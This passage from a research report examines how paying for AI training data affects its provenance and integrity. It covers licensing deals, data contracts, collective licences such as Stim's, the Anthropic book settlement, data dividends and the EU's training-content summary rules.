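A developer could pay people for records that already exist, as well as paying annotators to create new data. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) asked 2,500 Americans on Prolific about the archive of personal data that X, formerly Twitter, lets each user download. Some participants could donate their archive to university researchers. Others could sell it to a single buyer or on a marketplace with many buyers, at suggested prices between $0.25 and $2.

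In the first of two experiments, people were 12 to 25 percentage points more willing to share their data when they could sell it than when they were asked to donate it. Willingness was about 7 points higher with a marketplace than with a single buyer, but a higher suggested price made no difference. In the second experiment, people were slightly less willing to sell to private companies than to researchers, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. A tool that removed sensitive data before the sale had no significant effect.

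Most sellers on the marketplace named a price within the suggested range, well below the $5 to $10 that earlier studies had offered for such archives. The two prices aren't directly comparable because the marketplace sale required at least 25 willing buyers, so someone who asked for $1 could hope for $25 or more in total. The suggested prices may also have influenced what people thought their data was worth, much as higher pay did for Mason and Watts's workers.

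Payment could improve a dataset by bringing in people who would never donate, or distort it by attracting mainly those who need the money. In the first experiment, attitudes to privacy predicted who was willing to donate an archive but had almost no relation to who was willing to sell one, which hints that payment changed who took part. This pattern appeared under all four kinds of paid offer, but all four comparisons used the same group of donors, so an oddity in that group would affect them all. The pattern did not reappear in the second experiment, which had a new group of donors. A few differences by gender and political views did appear there, but with dozens of comparisons, some would be expected by chance.

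Everyone in the study was already taking surveys for money, so it can't show whether payment would recruit people who don't. Participants also never shared any data, because Alizadeh and Gilardi told them at the end that they wouldn't have to. The study therefore can't show how many people would have completed a sale, or whether anyone would have offered a fake archive or sold data from several accounts.

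### Applying the results to frontier training data

Suspected AI use differed about tenfold between Prolific and Mechanical Turk workers on the same pay. Developers therefore have good reason to care where their contractors come from and how the platform checks them. However, none of the studies that measured AI use varied pay, and Xu and Malkin kept it at $15 an hour throughout.

The experts who write and grade material for frontier models often earn several times that. They may do long tasks for the same company for months, and some contractors have lost their jobs over suspected AI use. An expert on $86 an hour has more to lose than someone taking a five-minute survey, but can also save far more work by cheating. The survey results can't be used to tell which matters more.

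A developer could measure the effect of pay on existing workers by randomly raising it for some contractors after they had accepted a job, as Ho and colleagues did. It would also have to advertise the same job at different rates, because higher pay changes who applies. Recording the screens of contractors who agreed to it would help show how they did the work. The developer would need about 550 people in each group, 11 times as many as in each of Xu and Malkin's groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AI use from 8% to 4%. Mercor could run such a trial with less than 4% of the contractors it says it hired in 2025.

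## What published licensing deals say about origin and creators

Developers buy much of their licensed data from publishers and platforms under private contracts. Two research teams have listed the deals that became public, and their lists give some idea of who gets paid. The text of a few contracts is also public and is better evidence of what sellers promise about where the data came from.

### Counting the deals

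Jia and colleagues list 73 deals from 2016 to 2025. They used public reports and company filings, and checked their list against other people's. No price is public for 57 of the deals. The known prices of the other 16 add up to $677.3 million. Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with contributors.

That total is only a rough guide to the size of the market because it combines five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp with one year of Google's payments to Reddit. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, including The New York Times's case against OpenAI. Without them, the share of entries with no public price falls only from 78% to 77%.

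Jia and colleagues write that creators' royalties are close to zero, but the only amount they have is $2,500, an author's half of the fee for one HarperCollins book. The deal's total depends on how many authors accepted. If 1,000 did, each with one book, they would get $2.5 million in all, less than half a percent of the $677.3 million. No amounts are public for the other five revenue-sharing deals. Two of these, with the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, share revenue with news publishers, who may or may not pass any of it on to journalists. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who tracks such deals, believed in September 2026 that ProRata had not yet paid its publishers.

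Oderinwale and Kazlauskas studied 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, using announcements, company filings and press reports, and found that seven pay the original creator. They describe the other 17 as rewarding only intermediaries, but in their table only nine of these are marked as paying creators nothing, and most of the rest are marked unclear, partial or not applicable. The 24 also include some transactions that aren't data licences, such as Meta's purchase of 49% of the annotation company Scale AI. Kazlauskas has a commercial interest in the subject because she runs Vana, a company that pools people's personal data and pays them for it.

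The two results, 8% and 29%, differ partly because Jia and colleagues looked for revenue sharing, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas counted any payment to creators. The teams also disagree about particular deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mention a royalty fund in sales by Shutterstock, an image library, to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple, and a 25% share for journalists at *Le Monde*. Jia and colleagues list five Shutterstock sales to those four buyers and *Le Monde*'s deal with OpenAI, but mark none of them as sharing revenue. Including these would double their count of revenue-sharing deals from six to 12.

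Even reported prices can be unreliable. Jia and colleagues put OpenAI's deal with the publisher Axel Springer at $20 million or more, while Quartz reports about $13 million a year for three years. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, Open Data Labs' online companion to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's paper, lists the same deal at $1 million to $5 million. It also lists $450 million for both the *Financial Times* and the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. This is apparently a mistake, since the paper gives that figure as Mercor's annual revenue.

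Both lists leave out private deals, and Jia and colleagues think theirs is skewed towards large, English-language and American ones. Including the private deals could change the results in either direction. A company that pays creators has a reason to advertise it, so public deals may make the market look better for creators than it is. But contracts with individual annotators and experts, which pay the creator directly, are mostly private.

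The counts support the claim that most public deals don't visibly share money with creators. But neither list records whether the seller supplied authors' names, consent records or editing histories, so the counts can't show how traceable the data are.

### One-off sales and record keeping

Jia and colleagues argue that a one-off sale ends the seller's stake in keeping records. This is plausible, but they did not compare the records kept for one-off and continuing sales. Their examples of lump-sum sales include a two-year deal with the Associated Press and the five-year deal with News Corp. Both sellers may want to renew, which gives them some reason to keep the buyer satisfied.

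Tempus' *Data License Agreement* (2024) is a rare signed contract that outsiders can read, because Tempus, an American company that sells medical data, filed it with the US securities regulator. The buyer, Pegasos, is a Japanese joint venture with the investment company SoftBank. Its plans included building AI models for health care in Japan. Pegasos agreed to pay a single non-refundable fee of ¥7.5 billion (close to $50 million at the time) for a first batch of patient records.

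Tempus still has duties after the sale. If a record doesn't meet the agreed specifications, Tempus must correct or replace it. If Tempus later receives more information about a patient, it must supply an update, free at first and then for a fee per record. To do this, it has to keep track of which records it sold, even though it sold them for a one-off price.

However, Tempus also had a continuing stake through its shares in Pegasos. If it stops being a shareholder, it no longer has to supply data or updates. This fits the broader idea behind Jia and colleagues' argument, that sellers maintain data while they have something to gain from it. But it also suggests that the timing of payment is a poor measure of what sellers have to gain.

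Recurring payments may not help if they go to the wrong party. Google's annual payments to Reddit give a stake in the data to the company but not to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

### What sellers promise

Tempus promises that it has obtained all the rights and consents that Pegasos needs. Defined.ai, which sells speech, text and image data, promises much less in its standard terms, the *Data License Agreement* (2022). It supplies the data "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it has title to them, but it agrees to cover a customer's losses if someone claims that permitted use of the data infringes their US intellectual property or data protection rights. This protects the customer from some of the costs of bad provenance but provides no information about where the data came from.

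A promise about rights is also weaker if it covers only what the seller knows. In Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template for sharing training data, the provider declares that it is "not aware" of restrictions on the data. A provider that never asked its contributors about restrictions could honestly sign this. Ezel's *AI Training Data License Agreement*, a template from a commercial supplier of legal documents, improves on this by having the seller describe the checks it made, list the limits on its sources, and report any right that someone later challenges.

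The deals protect integrity less than ownership. Outside the agreed specifications, Tempus disclaims responsibility for the "accuracy, completeness, and/or integrity" of third-party data. The specifications mostly require Tempus to try to supply records as recent, complete and good as those its other customers get. A false record could meet that standard if every customer got the same one. Defined.ai doesn't promise that its data are free of harmful code.

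Neither company promises that its data contain no machine-written material. Such a promise may seem unnecessary for patient records, but it would matter to anyone who bought written answers or conversations from Defined.ai. A useful clause would have to specify what help from software is acceptable, since many people use software to correct their spelling, and what counts as proof, since detectors of machine-written text make too many mistakes to settle a dispute about a single answer.

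Delivery terms can also determine how much information about the data a buyer receives. Defined.ai's standard terms allow delivery "electronically, on tangible media, or by other means" and don't require a specific file format or information about each item's origin. They also forbid customers to try to "derive or gain access to the source of the Data". The clause probably protects trade secrets and contributors' privacy, but a customer who suspected one contributor of faking hundreds of recordings might break the contract by trying to identify that person.

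Similarly, Pegasos is not allowed to try to identify patients, doctors or medical practices. The restriction makes sense because Tempus removed patients' identities to comply with American health privacy law. Pegasos can therefore trace a record to Tempus but must rely on Tempus to trace it further.

The table shows which outcome each kind of term could improve, and who could enforce it.

| Term | Outcome it could improve | Who can enforce it |
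|---|---|---|
| Seller has the necessary rights | Provenance | Buyer |
| Seller covers losses from infringement claims | Provenance, by making carelessness costly | Buyer |
| Seller keeps source records and shows them on request | Provenance and integrity | Buyer |
| Seller repairs or replaces faulty records | Integrity | Buyer |
| No machine-written material | Integrity | Buyer, if it can prove a breach |
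| Delivery includes information about each item's origin | Provenance | Buyer |
| Buyer keeps notices of origin on copies | Provenance | Seller |
| Buyer deletes items when the seller reports that users have removed them | Provenance, because the buyer has to keep item identifiers | Seller |
| Buyer destroys the data when the licence ends | None, and auditability may get worse | Seller |
| Seller may audit the buyer | Auditability, but only for the seller | Seller |
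| Both parties keep the terms secret | None, and auditability gets worse | Either party |

Contributors and independent auditors can't enforce these terms unless the contract gives them that right. Tempus and Pegasos state that their agreement has no third-party beneficiaries, so a patient could not sue under it, though privacy law might provide other remedies.

Existing audit rights may not cover the data's origins. Defined.ai can inspect its customers' records, but its standard terms give customers no right to inspect Defined.ai's. The Tempus–Pegasos contract has no visible audit clause for either party. Tempus' *Master Services Agreement* (2021) with the drug company AstraZeneca includes sections on audit rights and monitoring, so a large buyer can apparently negotiate for more. Law Insider's *Data Usage for AI Sample Clauses* reproduces a supply contract clause that requires a company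 selling AI systems to keep records of its data sources and show them to the buyer on request. A similar clause in a data licence would let a developer check a suspicious item's history, but it would not help the public unless the developer shared what it found.

Deletion clauses can make auditing harder. When a licence from Defined.ai ends, the customer must delete or return every copy of the data and certify that it has done so. The terms don't require it to delete models trained on the data, so a model could stay in use after the customer had deleted or returned the data an auditor would need to examine. If the contract allowed it, the customer could keep a fingerprint of each file and use it to show later whether a particular file had been in the dataset.

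Confidentiality limits what readers can learn from even a published contract. Tempus and Pegasos agreed to keep their terms and prices secret for the life of the agreement and three years afterwards, except where the law requires disclosure. They also agreed to settle most disputes in confidential arbitration, so one over faulty records might never become public. Tempus blacked out the number of records, the categories of data and even the definition of a "record" in the version it filed with the regulator.

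### What happens to one person's post

Paying for each work separately tends to produce a detailed record. HarperCollins had to ask authors for permission and pay those who agreed, so it needs to know which books it licensed and who wrote them. The deal lasts three years, according to Open Data Labs, so the publisher also needs to know when each permission ends. A platform that sells everything its users have written can get paid without such a record.

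Suppose a Reddit user posts advice about repairing a boiler. Reddit can record the account name, the time, the forum and any later edits. Its terms of service let it sell access to the post, and Google pays one annual fee for this post and all the others. If Google trains a model on the post, its programs will probably extract the text, remove duplicates, discard low-quality material and split the rest into tokens. Unless the programs keep an identifier with the text throughout, Google may know that the text came from Reddit but not which account posted it. Jia and colleagues observe that information about licences and consent often disappears when people copy data.

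Google's $60 million annual fee gives Reddit little reason to track payments to individuals. Fortune (2025) reports that Reddit has more than 100 million daily users. If Reddit split the fee equally among them, each would get less than 60 cents a year.

Deletion notices give developers a better reason to track individual posts. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, companies that license Reddit's data must connect to a system that notifies them when users delete posts or comments. A developer can act on a notice only if it can find the post in its own datasets, so it needs to keep Reddit's identifier or an equivalent. A company that scrapes Reddit without a licence doesn't get these notices. A licence can therefore improve the provenance of individual posts, even though their authors receive nothing.

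It is unclear how well Reddit's system for notifying licensees of deleted posts works. The description of it comes from Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, in which Reddit has an interest in making its licences look protective. According to The Decoder, Reddit argues that without a licence or a connection to the notice system, nobody can confirm whether deleted posts remain in Anthropic's Claude models. But a notice doesn't prove that a licensed developer has deleted anything either. Removing a post from a dataset also doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

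Reddit's users have little power to check whether developers follow the deletion terms in its licences. They aren't parties to those licences, and would normally have to rely on Reddit to enforce the terms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic argues Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts. If that is right, Reddit can sell only the permission that its users gave it. A user who pasted in someone else's article could not give permission for that text, and Reddit and Google might not notice that it was copied.

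### From training to live retrieval

By late 2026, developers were increasingly paying for retrieval, in which an AI system fetches a document and reads it while answering a question, without changing the model's weights. Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, estimates that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of them. He says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so comparing these figures may overstate the fall in the use of licensed text for training.

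Open Data Labs labels 24 deals as retrieval and only seven as training, but this is weak evidence of a general shift toward retrieval. Eighteen of the retrieval deals involve Perplexity, and all seven training deals are sales by Shutterstock. Most of the other entries have no such label.

Recent news deals often mix the two uses or leave them unclear. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year to use its content in AI products. Reach, publisher of the British newspapers the *Mirror* and the *Express*, has a usage-based deal covering Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant. Neither description specifies whether the articles will be used for training.

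In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described reports that Reddit would not extend the agreement that lets Google train on its posts. Reddit had earlier discussed a new kind of deal with Google and OpenAI that would pay it more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers, according to Quartz.

Data licensing remains a small but growing business for Reddit. The company's non-advertising revenue, which comes mainly from data licensing, was $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about $48 million, based on total revenue of $895 million (ykevinzhang, 2026, *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*) and advertising revenue of $847 million (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*).

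Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit also planned to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it. A login requirement would make a licence more valuable and could reduce the number of copies that never receive deletion notices. It would also make it harder for outside researchers to compare a model's output with the original posts.

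Retrieval is easier to trace than training. A developer that pays for each use needs a log of the documents it fetched, and the AI system can link to those documents so readers can check the answer. If an article turns out to be false, the developer can stop fetching it, but deleting the file doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

A retrieval log covers only the documents that the system fetched. It doesn't show what the model was trained on, or whether the training data included older copies of the same publisher's articles. A retrieved article could also enter later training data indirectly. OpenAI lists users' conversations among its training sources, and a conversation may contain an answer that paraphrases the article. Unless the developer keeps the link between the answer and the article, the paraphrase would enter the corpus without a record of its source.

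If developers spend more on retrieval and less on training rights, they may rely more on scraped or machine-generated text for training, so contracts would cover less of the corpus. When a training licence ends, a developer might also stop receiving deletion notices while keeping older datasets that contain posts their authors have since removed.

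## Collective licences, royalties and data dividends

A songwriter or a novelist with two books in print usually can't negotiate directly with an AI developer the way a large publisher can. Serena Dederding, general counsel of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), told a committee of the UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between the larger developers and the larger publishers and media companies. Collective schemes try to include everyone else. How much these schemes improve provenance records depends mostly on how they divide the money.

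### How a collecting society works

A café that plays music can't ask every composer for permission, so it buys one licence from a collecting society that represents many of them. A songwriter registers each song with the society, along with the co-writers' names and shares, and gives the society a mandate, which is permission to license the song for certain uses. The society then sells licences that cover its whole catalogue. Licensees report what they used, and the society deducts its costs from the fees and distributes the rest.

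Registration and the mandate create provenance records of who claims to have made a work and what uses they allow. These records rely on what the member reports, and a society may learn of a false claim only when someone disputes it.

Usage reports vary much more. A streaming service logs every play, but a café usually keeps no log, so the collecting society estimates what the café played from samples or radio playlists. A payment to a songwriter is then poor evidence that any café played their song.

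For AI training, a full usage report would list the works in each training run. A developer that kept such a list would have good provenance for the licensed part of its data. But a collecting society could instead divide the developer's fee according to how often each song is streamed, and rights holders would then be paid without any record of which works the model was trained on.

### Licences for music, text and websites

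Stim, the Swedish music society, launched a collective AI licence in 2025. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, licensees must use independent attribution technology to trace each output to the human works that influenced it. The preferred provider is Sureel. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* adds that developers must build this technology into the training process. Rightsholders share a fee that depends partly on how many of their works the developer used, and they also get a share of later revenue from the model and its music.

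The licence therefore relies on a count of works used, which is factual, and on attribution scores, which are estimates. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, writes that the technology makes revenues "auditable in real time". An auditor could check whether Stim had applied the scores correctly, but the scores are rough and open to manipulation, so the list of works used is the more reliable record.

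Stim also asks for consent song by song. Its members voted to create a separate category of AI rights, and since June 1, 2026 it has covered all members who haven't opted out. Stim (2026) explains that a song still can't be licensed for AI until its creator approves it. Each licensed song should then have a record of consent, though the catalogue will be small if few members approve their songs.

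Take-up was small at first. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm startup that helps people make covers and AI-generated songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license* describes a launch with two startups, but RouteNote's *STIM AI music licence* identifies the second as Sureel, which supplies the attribution technology. RouteNote also says the pilot included "only a limited number of works". There were no payments to report when *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem* appeared. The licence also can't bring in money from existing models by companies such as Suno and Udio, which trained them without Sureel's technology.

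The CLA, which licenses copying from books and magazines in the UK, has moved more slowly. It planned to offer a training licence in the third quarter of 2025, then moved the launch to 2026. Dederding told Parliament that the licence would cover text only, for training, fine-tuning and retrieval. In March 2026, the Australian Copyright Agency reported that the first stage had opened and that publishers could opt in. The CLA was still assembling a catalogue to license at that point.

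Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* describes an Australian licence that lets employees put news articles into prompts for workplace AI tools. It also mentions a US licence from the Copyright Clearance Center for training AI systems. Payment under a prompt licence covers what employees paste into a model, so it creates no record of training data.

The RSL Collective, a non-profit launched in September 2025, applies collective licensing to websites. Publishers attach machine-readable licence terms to their sites, and the collective negotiates for its members. Reddit was among its first supporters, but no major AI developer had publicly agreed to pay when it launched. If the member is a platform like Reddit, the provenance record may again name only the platform and not the users who wrote the content.

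Some creators get a share through their employer instead of a collecting society. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for example, get 25% of its AI licensing income. The newspaper would need only a payroll list to divide that share equally, but it would need a log from the developer to pay journalists according to whose articles the developer used.

### What the Anthropic settlement list shows

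The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit. Three writers sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In June 2025, a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Because it owed money for each book, the two sides needed a list of them.

*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out which books qualify for the settlement. Each book had to be in the version of LibGen or PiLiMi, two pirate libraries, that Anthropic downloaded. It also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US copyright registration. The registration had to be made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. The final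 list has 482,460 works, each identified by its registration number.

Anthropic took at least five million copies from LibGen and another two million from PiLiMi, according to Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025). The list therefore equals about 7% of that total, though some of the copies were probably duplicates. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the vast majority of the omitted books were foreign or had no US registration. An author whose book is missing from the list therefore can't conclude that Anthropic never had it.

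An author whose book is on the list also cannot conclude that Claude was trained on it. Anthropic states in the settlement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. Press accounts often miss this. For example, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the payment as a price for the pirated text used to train Claude.

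Anthropic's statement and the *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California could both be true, though they seem at odds. The order describes the company choosing subsets of its library to train "various large language models under development". But the library also held books that Anthropic had bought, cut from their bindings and scanned, and some of those models may never have gone on sale. Claude could also have learned a listed book from a different copy, such as a scan of a purchased paperback.

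The list could therefore be wrong as a record of training, because it can include a pirated novel that was not used to train any released model and omit a novel that Anthropic bought, scanned and trained on. It is good evidence of what Anthropic downloaded, because the authors' lawyers had extensive access to evidence before they settled. Anthropic's statement about training is harder to check from outside. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, which protects the authors but also removes material that an auditor could have compared with its training data.

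The list did improve records of who owns the books. The settlement administrator gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers, authors' groups, the US Copyright Office and Amazon. By April 16, 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or roughly $31 per listed work. That expense is reasonable for a book that earns about $3,000, but not for a forum post worth a few cents.

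Through the claims, some authors also learned that their publisher had never registered their copyright, although their contract required it. Writer Beware reports that Macmillan accepted most of the blame and promised to pay affected authors what they would have received. Macmillan first has to find out whether Anthropic downloaded these authors' books, and as far as Writer Beware knows, only the LibGen dataset is publicly available.

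The payment rule makes several kinds of cheating difficult. Each book earns one fixed share, which its author and publisher divide, so filing under three names does not increase the payment. Nobody can add new books to collect money either, because a book had to be registered years before anyone knew about the payment. A continuing royalty scheme would not have this second protection. Scammers have targeted the claimants instead, and the Authors Guild warns of look-alike websites set up to exploit the settlement.

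The court approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. In September, the authors' lawyers expected the first payments in the first half of November, according to *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website later listed the week of November 23 and put the first instalment at about 70% of each award. Faisal reports that payments of $2,203.56 a book began to arrive that week. The remainder depends on a final deposit from Anthropic, which he expects by about December 19. Owners who disagree about their shares of a book have to wait for a later round. Two law firms have appealed against their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

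### From data as labour to data dividends

Copyright schemes leave out most of the people whose data developers use, since few people register their forum posts or shopping habits. In 2018, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and their co-authors proposed in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that companies treat data as something people produce rather than as a free by-product of internet use. Eric Posner and Weyl made a similar case in *Radical Markets* the same year, arguing that people who earn nothing for their data have little reason to make it good. They also proposed data unions, since one user has no bargaining power against a platform. These unions could negotiate for their members, organise strikes and vouch for the quality of members' data.

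Unlike a wage, a data dividend does not depend on what a person contributed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for one in 2019, but it never became law. A familiar precedent is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents an equal share of money derived from the state's oil. They have to prove that they live in Alaska, but not that they helped produce the oil.

A proposal in India falls between a data dividend and a copyright licence. *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2025) describes a government working paper that calls its plan "One Nation, One License, One Payment". The committee behind it rejected exceptions that would let developers train on copyrighted works for free. Creators couldn't refuse permission, but a central body would collect royalties for them. If a developer's royalties are a percentage of its revenue, it can calculate them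 without knowing which works it used. The central body would then need some other basis for dividing the money, and could easily fall back on estimates.

Working data cooperatives are mostly small, and selling training data is not their main business. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, pooled trip data from ride-hailing drivers and sold analyses of it. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members decide which medical studies can use their health records, but doesn't pay them. It still keeps detailed consent records, which suggests that members' control over their data can be enough reason to keep such records.

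Jia and colleagues suggest data unions formed around a particular task. A developer would test samples from many small sources on a small model, estimate which combination would help most, and buy from those contributors as a group. Selling as a group could give contributors more bargaining power, but they would still have to divide the money. Jia and colleagues consider recording combinations of sources from potentially millions of people without using too much storage an open problem.

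### Four ways to divide a million dollars

Suppose a data union has $1 million to distribute among 10,000 members, who have registered a million articles in total. One member, a careful writer, has registered 10 articles. Another, a spammer, has registered 1,000 articles written by a chatbot. An audit finds that the developer trained on 200,000 of the registered articles, including all 10 of the writer's and 20 of the spammer's. An attribution method assigns 0.03% of the total score to the writer and 0.004% to the spammer.

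| Rule | Writer gets | Spammer gets | Record needed | Cheapest way to cheat | Privacy cost of identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | $100 | $100 | A list of members | Open a second account | Everyone proves who they are, but nobody has to reveal what they wrote |
| Equal per item | $10 | $1,000 | A register of articles and owners | Generate more articles, or cut them into pieces | Links each article to a legal name, including articles under pen names |
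| By attribution score | $300 | $40 | The register, the training data and access to the model | Alter articles to raise their scores | The same link, possibly shared with whoever calculates the scores |
| By audited usage | $50 | $100 | The register and the developer's training log | Write filler that passes the developer's filters | The same link, plus a history of how the developer used each person's work |

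The equal dividend is the only one of these rules that gives the spammer no reason to produce spam. With *N* members, everyone gets $1,000,000/*N* whether they register one article or a thousand. The writer therefore has no financial reason to write an eleventh article either. An equal dividend may be a fair way to share the profits of AI, but it does nothing for provenance, because the union can calculate every payment from the membership list without recording who wrote what or whether the developer used it.

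It also shifts the incentive from faking data to faking members. A second account would raise the spammer's income from $100 to almost $200. Preventing this in a national scheme would take something like a government identity check for everyone, although the agency running the checks wouldn't need to see anyone's data.

Payment per item has the opposite fault. It requires a register of articles, which helps auditors, but it also pays people to fill that register with junk. The spammer can raise their income from $1,000 to about $1,998 by cutting each article in two. Someone who registers 250 poisoned articles, which can be enough to create a simple backdoor, collects about $250. The settlement with Anthropic avoided this problem by paying only for books that already existed.

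Attribution scores treat the writer best in this example, but only because the invented scores are accurate.

Audited usage relies on the developer's filters to discard most of the spam before anyone is paid for it. The spammer still earns twice as much as the writer, because the rule pays for articles that are used, whether or not they are useful. But the rule requires a list of what went into training, which is the record an auditor most needs. The developer could leave articles off that list, though this saves money only if it pays a fee per article instead of a fixed sum. If usage includes retrieval, contributors could also fake requests for their own articles, much as fraudsters fake plays on music streaming services.

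A union can reduce the loss of privacy by checking identities itself and giving the developer only a code for each member. The developer could then trace a bad article to a code and ask the union to investigate, without learning the writer's name. But someone who joined two unions would have two codes, and the developer couldn't tell that both belonged to the same person.

### Bargaining for records

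The few licensing contracts that outsiders can read give contributors no right to inspect anything. A collecting society or union could change this because it would be the seller. It could insist on a training log and hire an auditor, which a single songwriter lacks the leverage and money to do. Stim made attribution a condition of its licence, and Songfox accepted.

Songfox is a startup, though, and a large developer might refuse to negotiate, especially if the law lets it use the works without permission. According to the CLA, 88% of those who responded to a British government consultation through the online survey wanted the law to require licences in all cases. People who answer such surveys tend to have a stake in the result, and the CLA sells licences, so the figure reflects rightsholders' views better than the public's.

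The main argument against collective licences is that they can make records seem unnecessary. A developer that pays one fee for a whole catalogue has permission to use everything in it, so tracking individual works would only add to its costs. Jia and colleagues argue that blanket licences also let aggregators dictate prices to scattered contributors. They cite a review of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that over 70% were missing licence information and that more than half of the stated licences were wrong. A collecting society that passed on its whole catalogue without identifiers for each work would add to that problem.

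A blanket licence can still require detailed reporting. A collecting society could charge a fixed fee for its catalogue, require the developer to keep an identifier with every work, and use the resulting log only to divide the money among members. The developer would have to pay for the tracking and might worry about revealing its training methods to rivals, so the society would probably have to accept a lower fee or keep the log confidential. Members could check their payments against a confidential log, but the public couldn't use it to find out what the model was trained on.

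## Dataset audits and public disclosure of paid data

Independent researchers have learned most of what they know about the records behind training data from datasets that anyone can download. Purchased datasets are usually private, so outsiders depend on what developers publish about them, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### Tracing public datasets

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the audit that Jia and colleagues cite for missing and mistaken licences. It covered 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. The team collected each dataset's licence information from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data, and from Papers with Code, an index of research. An annotator then searched for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data and not just to the accompanying code, and recorded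 whether it allowed commercial use. If a dataset had several licences, the team used the strictest. Volunteers also searched about 500 academic papers for the original sources of the text.

Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators' search cut that share to 31%, so many datasets had a licence that the site didn't show. Among the licences the sites did list, only Hugging Face's had the error rate above 50% that the audit's abstract reports. Hugging Face listed licences for 569 datasets, and the auditors disagreed with 309 of them (54%). The audit's figures imply error rates of 33% on GitHub and 14% on Papers with Code. People often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

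Mahari and colleagues also found that the original sources often get lost as people repackage datasets, and that 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that their creators had not identified.

The group's later studies were broader. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) tracked how 14,000 web domains changed their rules for crawlers. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) examined nearly 4,000 public datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although more than 80% of the content they drew on carried non-commercial restrictions. A buyer who checks only a dataset's own licence could easily miss restrictions on its sources.

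These audits can't show whether payment improves records, because they cover public datasets and don't compare bought data with free data. Only the buyer and the seller could repeat such an audit on a typical purchased dataset.

### What European law asks about each source

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. How much they must disclose depends on how they got the data.

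| Kind of data | Sources the developer must name | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Each dataset, with a link | How the developer chose parts of a dataset, if it didn't use the whole |
| Pages the developer scraped | The top 10% of web domains, by amount of content (fewer for small companies) | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, and the types of content and site |
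| Data licensed by rightsholders or their representatives | None | Whether the developer has such licences, and for which media (text, images, video or audio) |
| Other private data from third parties | Only datasets that are already publicly known | The media, with a general description of the content and its languages |
| Commissioned labels and human feedback | None | A description in the developer's own words |

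Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data. They need only tick "yes" and then a box for each medium. The category includes collective licences, sales by aggregators and data sold by individual users, so the same few ticks would cover most of the licensing schemes that developers use or might adopt.

Buying data can reduce what the public learns about it. A developer that scrapes large amounts of text from Reddit should list reddit.com among its top domains. If it buys the same posts from Reddit, it only has to tick the box for licensed text.

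The European Commission says it wants to protect trade secrets, and that rightsholders don't need public notice of licences they signed themselves. This is reasonable for a company like News Corp, but less convincing for the volunteers who write Reddit's posts, because they are not parties to Reddit's contracts. It also doesn't help a researcher trying to find out which archive a model's false claim came from. The Commission designed the summary form mainly to help people enforce their legal rights, so it works poorly as a check on integrity.

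Developers don't have to state on the form how much of the corpus is paid data either. They give only a total for each medium, by choosing one of three very broad ranges. The largest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these ranges and argues that developers should have to give precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Developers don't have to report documents that a model retrieves but doesn't learn from, so they can leave many of the newer news deals out of the summary.

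### What developers wrote on the form

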